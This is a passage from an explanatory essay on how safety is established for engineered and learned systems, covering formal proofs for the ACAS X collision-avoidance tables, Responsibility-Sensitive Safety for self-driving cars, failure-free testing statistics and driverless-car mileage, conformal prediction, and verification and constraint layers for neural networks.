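| Backup controller | The model is right for the backup manoeuvre | Within a stated limit until the manoeuvre ends | The monitor detects the danger in time |

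### The ACAS X proofs

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it has to avoid a collision by climbing or descending. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions to do this, called advisories. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The advisories come mainly from a huge table of scores. To produce it, the designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a program calculated which advisory has the best expected result in each situation. A near-collision counts as very bad and an unnecessary alert as slightly bad, so avoiding near-collisions is a soft constraint with a large penalty. (Researchers later trained neural networks to replace tables of this kind, and those need different proofs.)

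According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021), verifying the table directly would mean considering at least half a trillion cases. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first proved, without using the table, at which positions and speeds each advisory is safe. They then compared the table's choices with these safe regions.

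Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who obeys it accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* or more and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The lowest path that she can fly is a parabola followed by a straight line. If the other aircraft stays more than 100 feet below every point of that path whenever the two are horizontally close, it can't come too near, however steeply she climbs. Jeannin and colleagues turned this picture into a formula and checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover, which is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the logic's rules. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) condenses the theorem to one line:

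$$(init \wedge L^{-1}) \rightarrow [((advisory;\, ?L^{-1} \cup skip);\, acc;\, motion)^*]\; nocol .$$

$L^{-1}$ is the condition that the current advisory is safe to follow indefinitely, and *init* contains simple facts, for example that distances aren't negative. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test $?L^{-1}$ or keeps the old one (*skip*). The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that *nocol*, the absence of a near-collision, holds after every possible sequence of rounds.

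The theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, that the system has exact positions and speeds for both, and that the pilot responds within a set time. Under these assumptions, Jeannin and colleagues checked about 648.6 billion points of the table. When they allowed the pilot three seconds to react, the table's choice was outside the safe region at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, although another advisory was inside it. The remaining 97.7% includes points where the proof covered no advisory, so it is not a safety rate.

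One of their counterexamples begins with two aircraft approaching head-on, 4,000 feet apart horizontally. One is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If nobody intervened, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would level off in the path of the other aircraft, and about 20 seconds later they would pass 67 feet apart. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers were already correcting when the paper appeared.

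In another case the advisory was also "do not climb", and the near-collision resulted from what the pilot might do in the three seconds before obeying it. In two other cases the table gave no advisory when it should have. In one, an aircraft 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally was descending at 3,000 feet per minute. An immediate instruction to descend would have prevented the near-collision, but the strongest one available a second later would not have.

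Many of the 15 billion points were less serious than they look, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow each advisory forever, while ACAS X can issue a new one every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines an advisory as "safeable" if a later advisory can still correct it in time. This is much the same idea as recursive feasibility. By this test, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed speed and strength of the pilot's response.

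These cases deserve more attention because the proofs don't guarantee that a later instruction can correct them. In one, both aircraft were descending, the upper one was 300 feet higher and sinking faster, and the advisory to the lower one was to maintain its descent. An instruction to climb at the outset would have avoided a near-collision, but by the time the pilot could follow a new instruction, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent would have. Not every counterexample is dangerous, though, because the safe regions leave out some harmless situations.

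The proofs also do not show that the rest of the system is safe. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the points stored in the table, but ACAS X calculates values between those points in flight. They also report that the developers had found one of the "do not climb" errors independently, by simulation, so testing worked as well as proof for that error. The proof added a set of safe regions that cover infinitely many flight paths and that engineers can reuse for every later version of the table.

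The 2015 paper proposed several ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. One is to give advisories outside those regions a prohibitive penalty when calculating the table, though safety would still be a soft constraint. Another is to check each final advisory in flight and replace it if a provably safe one exists. This would be a safety filter, and Jeannin and colleagues note that it gives the stronger guarantee whenever the model's assumptions hold.

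The assumption of straight flight is the hardest to accept, since a pilot who notices another aircraft may well turn or climb. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced it with a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre within stated limits, even in ways that increase the danger. They proved that from suitable starting positions the pilot who receives the advisory always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision. The limits are necessary because no strategy works against an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre one's own. The earlier theorem covers every way of obeying a safe advisory, whereas the game theorem shows only that a successful response exists, which the pilot still has to fly.

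### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Drivers depend on one another's behaviour even more than pilots do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, concede that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car in the middle of a crowded motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. They therefore aim instead for a self-driving car that never causes an accident. They base their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on the legal duty to take reasonable care.

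The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might still be accelerating, at a rate of at most $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more, and the rule assumes that the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ or less. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+ ,$$

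where the $+$ replaces a negative result with zero. The formula extends the rule for the shuttle by subtracting the distance that the front car covers while braking. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the result is about 29 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The authors prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. A car can also deal with each neighbour separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require it to speed up for one neighbour and slow down for another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel,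 with a formal proof in KeYmaera X, a later version of the theorem prover used for ACAS X.

Critics object mainly to the assumptions about other drivers. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 5 metres more than the rule gives it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists reasons why nobody can know the right value. The front car may have been fitted with better brakes or tyres, or it may brake on a cleared strip of road while the rear car is on ice. The rear car's brakes may be wet or worn, and its sensors are never exact. Intel supported the study while using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye.

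Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car before either has stopped. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². If the rear car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the formula gives a safe gap of 4.6 metres, but the rear car needs 18.6. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is required to, but an engineer who overlooks that condition could apply the formula where the proof gives no guarantee.

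Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the objection about braking. They acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and that an accident might follow. A very high $b_{\max}$ would cover almost every car, but it would make drivers treat the vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They argue that regulators should therefore choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. This is a good way to settle what a driver is entitled to assume, and so who is to blame, but it doesn't protect passengers when the car in front brakes harder than the chosen value.

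A later paper, *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019), proposes using the same rules to brake automatically for human drivers. It accepts that faulty hardware, software errors, missed obstacles or drivers who don't comply could still cause accidents. It estimates that such failures would occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, so the system would prevent at least 99% of accidents. The proof covers the guarantee about following distances, but not the estimated failure rate on which the 99% figure depends.

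Koopman and colleagues show that caution alone can't solve the problem, using a table of following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. If the front car can brake at up to 1 *g*, a following car on a good surface needs about 40 metres, and one on ice needs almost 700. Nobody would accept a 700-metre gap on a dry day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges, each with its own proof and its own distance, and letting the car switch between them. The car might still pick the wrong range, and they treat that remaining uncertainty as a matter of probability. If a car sometimes mistakes ice for dry road, the proof for dry roads doesn't guarantee its safety at those times, and only measurement can establish how often this happens.

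## What testing and statistics can establish

Engineers can estimate how often a car mistakes ice for dry road by driving it onto ice many times and counting the mistakes. Counting none doesn't prove that the rate is zero. A car that makes the mistake once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without one. But a clean result makes high rates implausible, and engineers can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

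### The limit from a test without failures

Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails in one trial. If $p$ is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

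The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is 1%. A car with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing this test. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular car's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test. Failures during the test raise the limit, to about $4.7/n$ after one and $6.3/n$ after two.

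The same rule applies to hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the $3/n$ rule, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

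In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this arithmetic. One was to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A curve fitted to these rates reached the level needed for aircraft after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken several hundred thousand years of testing. Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and decide each output by vote. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for all of them.

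Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to expect one failure at the aircraft-level failure rate. A program that issues one timetable a day might qualify. But someone or something has to judge each test answer. If a program can do that quickly, the operator can use it to check every timetable in service, which is better than estimating how often an unchecked one would be wrong.

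Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a system should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 1% chance of another 99,000. An observer who expects more must have other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers were right. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on how much testing people can afford.

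### Driverless cars

Human drivers set an easier target than aircraft software does. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
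|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test shows it | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would rarely pass the test. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. They concluded that, before releasing the cars, developers could not show by test driving alone that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

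Fleets have since grown far beyond that assumption. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the last three months. That is more than the 161 million miles in the table, so injury rates can now be compared, and the comparisons favour the driverless cars. Clubic reports that the distance is still too short to analyse fatal crashes separately. At 50 million miles a quarter, driving 11 billion miles would take about 55 years.

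A fleet that is much more than 20% better would need fewer miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimate and two similar ones for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for the 11-billion-mile estimate, because Kalra and Paddock's improved fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, but it matters more for a real fleet with only a few deaths.

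The Waymo fleet has been involved in a fatal crash, so the 275 million miles don't apply to its record. *Data*, a news report about the company's cars in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the claim covers only deaths the car causes or all deaths in crashes that involve it. Analysts need to settle that before they count, because one failure raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

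Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers on public roads. Large fleets have therefore made it practical to measure the risk, but mainly after release, when the people in and around the cars are already exposed to it.

### Conformal prediction

A different kind of statistical guarantee applies to the next prediction instead of the long-run failure rate. Suppose a neural network predicts how long each shuttle will take to cross the single track. Conformal prediction turns its single guess into a range that contains the true time with a chosen probability, say 95%. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, set out the procedure, which for the shuttles has four steps:

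1. Train the network on some past crossings and then leave it unchanged.
2. Let it predict 99 other crossings, called the calibration set, and record how many minutes each prediction was off.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, which might be 1.5 minutes.
4. For the next crossing, report the predicted time plus or minus 1.5 minutes.

The proof assumes only that the 99 old crossings and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the range contains the true time. A poor network makes larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they contain the true time just as often.

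Promising that failures are rare still requires many cases. To promise 99%, the operator has to use the largest of the 99 errors, and to promise 99.9%, it needs at least 999 crossings. To promise a miss rate of one in a billion, it would need almost a billion crossings.

The 95% is also an average over all shuttles. If the slow shuttle B makes 5% of the crossings, the range could miss all of them and still cover 95% overall. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately, but someone must first know which groups matter.

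### From a prediction to a safe decision

The operator uses the range of crossing times to choose a gap between opposing shuttles. The usual method allows only decisions that would be safe for every value in the range. If the network predicts 10.2 minutes, the range is 8.7 to 11.7, so the gap must be at least 11.7 minutes. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* that this method demands more than safety requires. If the crossing takes only 8 minutes, the time falls outside the range, but the gap is still safe.

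Their alternative calibrates the decisions directly. Engineers define a family of sets of decisions that shrinks as a number $\lambda$ increases. For the shuttles, this could be all gaps at least as long as the predicted time plus $\lambda$. Each calibration crossing gets a score, the smallest $\lambda$ at which every gap in the set would have been safe. Here that is simply the true time minus the predicted one, so crossings that were faster than predicted have negative scores and don't lengthen the gap. If the 95th smallest of the 99 scores is 1.1 minutes, every gap of 11.3 minutes or more is allowed. In general, the method guarantees that

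$$\Pr\{D(X) \subseteq A(X,Y)\} \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $X$ is what the operator knows, $Y$ is what it doesn't know yet, $D$ is the set of decisions that the method allows, $A$ is the set that is truly feasible, and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk, here 5%. Because the promise covers the whole set, a solver can then pick any decision in it for any reason, such as the shortest wait.

That last property is valuable because solvers tend to choose decisions that learned models get wrong. Ovalle and colleagues study problems in which nobody has a formula for a constraint, so the solver uses a model fitted to data. If the model underestimates the danger of an unusual decision, that decision looks better than it is, and a solver searching for the best option is likely to choose it. Their method accepts a decision only if the whole conformal range for its outcome is within the permitted limits.

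But the calibration cases were a random sample, whereas the solver selects its decision, so exchangeability alone doesn't give the guarantee. Ovalle and colleagues also assume that, among decisions that are truly feasible, passing the solver's test doesn't change the chance that the range is right. Their method reached its target rates in experiments, but the assumption may not hold elsewhere if the solver is good at exploiting errors. Bao and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they calibrate the whole set before the solver chooses from it.

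### The scenario approach

An operator could also skip the network, time a sample of crossings and set the gap to the longest time recorded. This is a simple example of the scenario approach, in which a solver looks for a decision that satisfies the constraints in every sampled case. Samari and colleagues list this approach among the main ways to get guarantees from data when engineers have no accurate model.

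Suppose the operator will accept a gap that is too short for at most 1% of future crossings. A gap equal to the longest of $N$ sampled crossing times fails to meet this standard only if all $N$ crossings are among the fastest 99%, which has probability $0.99^N$. With 299 crossings, that probability is just under 5%.

The operator can be 95% confident that the gap is too short for at most 1% of later crossings. The remaining 5% is the risk that the sample happened to contain only fast crossings, in which case the operator can promise nothing. The calculation is the same as for a test without failures, because the chosen gap has in effect passed 299 trials. When a solver sets many quantities at once, there are more ways to fit the sample by luck, so the same guarantee requires more cases.

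Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss, where loss measures how bad an output is, so the average can be low even when the model does terribly on rare cases. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the loss to stay below a limit with probability one, meaning in all cases except a set whose total probability is zero. During training, each example has a weight, and the weight concentrates on the examples where the limit is hardest to meet.

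Training aims for the model to meet the limit with probability one, but a finite sample supports only a weaker guarantee, because a model that meets the limit in every sampled case may break it in others. The paper's formal definition of success therefore again has two layers. With high probability over the samples, the model must meet the limit in all but a small share of cases. Even that can be unattainable when rare cases have a large influence on the solution. The remedy is to cap the weights, which in effect relaxes the limit for a few examples. In an experiment with coding tasks for language models, the method reduced the largest losses.

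### What a 99% guarantee permits

If each decision is feasible with probability 99%, the expected number of violations in 1,000 decisions is 10. If the decisions are also independent, the probability that all 1,000 are feasible is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Under the same assumption, a 99% chance that all 1,000 are feasible requires each to be feasible with probability of about 99.999%. Conformal calibration at that level takes roughly 100,000 cases.

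*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds such allowances into the decision through chance constraints, which cap the probability of a violation. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, the system had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, against 1,000 to 3,000 for an existing method that performed equally well. This is a large improvement, but a shuttle controller that decides twice a second takes 10 million actions in 58 days, so at the same rate a single shuttle would collide about every 19 days. The guarantee also requires that the test data cover the real cases well and that some default action is known to be safe.

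### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable. If the operator timed all 299 crossings in one dry week, they amount to only one observation of the weather. On a wet day, when every crossing takes two minutes longer, most of the gaps calibrated in dry weather would be too short, even though the calculation was correct. Clustering like this doesn't change the expected number of violations over a representative year, but it can put most of them on the same few days.

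Distribution shift is the more general problem. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison covers cities with practically no snow and can't fully adjust for differences such as the time of day. The result is evidence about those streets, but nobody can use it to calculate how the cars would perform in a Swedish winter.

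The system also has to stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, warns that every software update could invalidate earlier experience and suggests that updates may be weekly. Waymo's fleet has recently driven about 3.8 million miles a week. If only the miles since the latest update counted, the company could barely support the easiest claim in Kalra and Paddock's table, the one about injuries, and only if nobody had been hurt.

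Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving unchanged, but it is hard to know how many to keep. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also warned that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce a worse one, with no limit on how much worse. A developer who fixes a failure and then removes it from the record is assuming that the fix worked.

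### Hazards that nobody modelled

The best argument for statistics is that a real-world test covers the whole system. If the operator had run the timetable 0, 3, 15 once with real shuttles and nobody aboard, B would still have been on the single track when C was due to enter. The trial would have exposed this even if nobody knew about the speed limit or suspected that the table of running times was wrong. It would also have tested the brakes, the clocks, the staff and the program that checks the timetable. A count of collisions includes those with causes that nobody had thought of, which a proof can't cover unless its model includes them.

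Engineers in other fields can add extra strength in case the real product differs from the model, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no comparable margin. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses concluding that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong". If so, a direct count of accidents is a useful check on these analyses because it doesn't share their assumptions.

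Counting works only if people record what happens. In a statement reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), David Harkey, the president of a research institute funded by American car insurers, said that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Even with perfect records, $n$ trials without a failure can't rule out hazards much rarer than $3/n$, and some of those could kill many people at once.

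Proof is most useful for these rare failures, because it can support a claim that a particular kind of failure never happens. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that engineers treat such evidence as raising the probability that a system has no faults. If engineers are 90% sure that a controller has no faults, its chance of running without a failure is at least 90% over a period of any length. An observer whose only evidence is 1,000 hours without a failure would put the chance of another 99,000 failure-free hours at 1%.

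The 90% figure needs evidence to support it, though, and it must cover the assumptions as well as the proof. A record of past proofs would be a natural source of that evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

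## Proofs about learned models

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed formula. It multiplies and adds its inputs and applies a few simple functions, so people can prove statements about it as they can about any other formula. Learned models can therefore carry guarantees. What engineers can prove depends partly on the size of the network, but mostly on whether they can write down the statement they want to prove.

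### Checking every input

Many networks consist largely of units that compute ReLU($z$), which equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) .$$

Suppose an engineer has to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the two units can't both reach 1 at once. The engineer then splits the inputs into two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second unit is 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, the first unit is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1.

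Programs called verifiers do this for larger networks, much as a constraint solver alternates between pruning and branching. They calculate bounds, and where the bounds are too loose, they split into cases according to whether a unit is zero or positive. A verifier that splits as often as necessary ends with a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time. In the worst case, each unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units produce a number of cases with 91 digits. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, note that the problem is NP-hard and that exact verifiers usually can't handle networks of practical size. Verifiers that rely on bounds alone are faster, but their results may be inconclusive, as with the bound of 2 above.

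In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues tried an early verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Developers had trained 45 small networks to replace a table of advisories that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It advises a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". One property requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks on which they checked it. They also found counterexamples to some other properties and ran out of time on a few.

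The proof covers every combination of the five numbers in that region, which simulation cannot do. But it shows only that the network advises some turn, not that the turn will keep the aircraft apart. To prove that, engineers also need a model of how both aircraft move, like the one in the ACAS X proofs.

Verifiers have since become much more capable, and their developers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. By 2023, its test networks ranged from those for ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 parameters each, to an image classifier with 138 million. The winner that year, α,β-CROWN, combined fast bounds with splitting. However, the properties for the large classifier allow only small changes to particular pictures, so a proof covers those pictures and their near-copies but not photographs in general.

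### Output layers that enforce the rules

Engineers can avoid analysing the network by adding a final layer that makes every output obey the rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes such a layer for networks that make several choices from fixed lists.

In the three-shuttle example, with starts between minute 0 and minute 15, only four timetables are feasible, and A starts at minute 0, 3, 12 or 15 in each of them. Suppose a network predicts A's start with probabilities of 50% for minute 1, 30% for minute 0 and 20% for minute 12. Starting A at minute 1 breaks no rule by itself, but it leaves no feasible times for B and C.

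CASPER prevents such dead ends by compiling the rules before the network is deployed. The program takes the variables in a fixed order, here A, B, C, and works backwards from the last. At each step, it finds the combinations of earlier choices that would leave the current variable without a value, and adds rules that forbid them. The compiled rules for A therefore exclude minute 1. In use, the layer works forwards, giving each variable the most probable value that the compiled rules still allow. A starts at 0, which leaves only 3 for B and 15 for C. The guarantee follows by induction, since each choice leaves at least one permitted value for the next variable.

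The layer also adjusts the probabilities so that the chosen value has the highest one. Minutes 0 and 1 both move to about 40%, with minute 0 slightly higher. Because this adjustment is a simple formula, developers can train the network with the layer attached.

The hard part of the problem is now the compilation, which can require computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables the rules tie together. Konathala and colleagues point out that no program can compile every set of rules quickly unless P equals NP. An operator whose rules stay fixed has to compile them only once, whereas a solver may need to run a long search every morning.

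In the main test, a network is given a map from the computer game *Warcraft II* and must find the easiest route from one corner to the opposite one. Forest, mountains and water are harder to cross than grass. A route is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal. The table gives the percentage of routes that were valid and the percentage that were also the easiest possible.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Cheapest, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Cheapest, 30×30 |
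|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CTSketch, an approximate method | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| CCN+, an earlier exact method | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| Trained with CASPER, layer then removed | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CASPER added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER in training and use | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

On the larger maps, every approximate method that finished produced valid routes less than 7% of the time. A network trained with the layer did hardly better once the layer was removed than one that never had it, while adding the layer to an already trained network made every route valid. The guarantee therefore comes from enforcement at the output, not from what the network learned in training.

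Only 12.1% of the valid routes on the large maps had the lowest possible cost, although 40.5% were within 10% of it. Konathala and colleagues attribute this mainly to the network's scores, which identify roughly the right corridor but rank neighbouring squares badly. Their comparison excludes methods in which a network estimates the cost of each square and a conventional shortest-path program finds the route. They regard that as a different task, which is fair for research on networks that predict routes directly. But an operator who only needs a valid route could use the conventional program, whose routes are always valid and have the lowest total estimated cost.

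A further test shows more clearly how far validity can be from correctness. A network reads up to 1,024 handwritten digits and gives their sum, and the rule is that the digits it reports must add up to the total it reports. With 16 digits, a network without the layer satisfied this rule in 4.3% of cases. A network with the layer always satisfied it, and its total was right about 85% of the time. With 1,024 digits, the network with the layer still satisfied the rule, but its total was right in only 2.4% of cases. A network that identifies 99.5% of digits correctly has less than a 1% chance of reading all 1,024 correctly, and the rule can't be used to identify which digits are wrong.

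For Sudoku puzzles with handwritten clues, the layer raised the share of correct boards from 25% for the best competing method to 66%. The guarantee is also weaker here, because compiling the rules for the whole board together is impractical. CASPER instead enforces the rule against duplicates separately in each of the 27 rows, columns and 3×3 boxes. Since every square belongs to one of each, correcting a row can leave a duplicate in a column. Adding a conventional solver at the end raised the share of correct boards to 84.7%. To judge a guarantee for such a system, a reader needs to know which rules the layer enforces jointly.

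Konathala and colleagues warn that their layer enforces a wrong constraint as reliably as a correct one, and that mistakes may go unnoticed because every output looks valid. One intended use of the layer is to stop a medical program from recommending drugs that are dangerous together. If the list of dangerous pairs omits one, the program can recommend that pair, and a doctor who has never seen the program break a rule may be less likely to check.

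### Building a limit into the network

CASPER corrects every output while the system is running. Francobaldi and Lombardi instead change the network during training until they can prove that its outputs need no correction. Their method suits rules that CASPER can't handle, such as limits on speeds or other continuous quantities.

Suppose a network sets a shuttle's speed, which must never exceed 20 m/s. A large and complicated part of the network computes an internal number $z$, and a simple last step multiplies it by 3. Francobaldi and Lombardi insert a clip between the two, which replaces any $z$ outside a range by the nearest value inside it. If the range is 0 to 8, the speed can't exceed 24, however the complicated part behaves. A solver finds the worst case, $z = 8$, and makes the smallest change to the last step that brings the speed down to 20, which lowers the multiplier to about 2.5.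 It then looks for another violation and stops when there is none. (With a single output, it would be easier to cap the speed itself, but the method also works for rules that link several outputs.)

The analysis is quick because it ignores the complicated part. It can also be too cautious, since that part may never produce a $z$ near 8. In that case, the original network was already safe and the change slows the shuttle unnecessarily.

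In one experiment with randomly generated rules, Francobaldi and Lombardi corrected all the training examples to obey the rules, then trained ordinary networks on them. In the worst cases, these networks still broke the rules on more than half of the test inputs. Networks with the clip broke none, but they were somewhat less accurate and took about twice as long to produce an answer. Correcting each answer with a general solver gave the same guarantee, but for rules about labels that must never occur together, it took up to about 8,000 times as long as an ordinary network.

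If violations remain after the last round of adjustments the program is allowed, it reports failure, and the developers have a network that is probably improved but has no proof. All the networks in the study passed. The proofs don't yet fully account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

### Networks that must supply evidence

A network can also produce the evidence for its own answer. Baruah and colleagues applied this to checking whether a processor will finish all its tasks on time. They first trained a network to answer yes or no. For processors with four tasks and fixed priorities, it was right more than 95% of the time, but in 1.8% of all cases it called an unsafe system safe. They considered any such error unacceptable for safety-critical systems.

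They then trained a different network to predict each task's response time. A conventional program checks the predictions as a certificate and accepts the system only if they all pass. In the earlier example, the door task ran for 3 ms, competed with a speed task (1 ms in every 4) and a motor task (2 ms in every 6), and had a deadline of 12 ms. Its true response time was 10 ms. If a network predicts 11, the program calculates how much work could arrive in 11 ms:

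$$3 + \left\lceil \tfrac{11}{4} \right\rceil \cdot 1 + \left\lceil \tfrac{11}{6} \right\rceil \cdot 2 = 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 .$$

All of it fits into 11 ms, so the program accepts the prediction, even though it isn't exact. A prediction of 9 ms fails because the same sum gives 10 ms. A prediction of 13 ms exceeds the deadline, so the program rejects the system even though it is safe.

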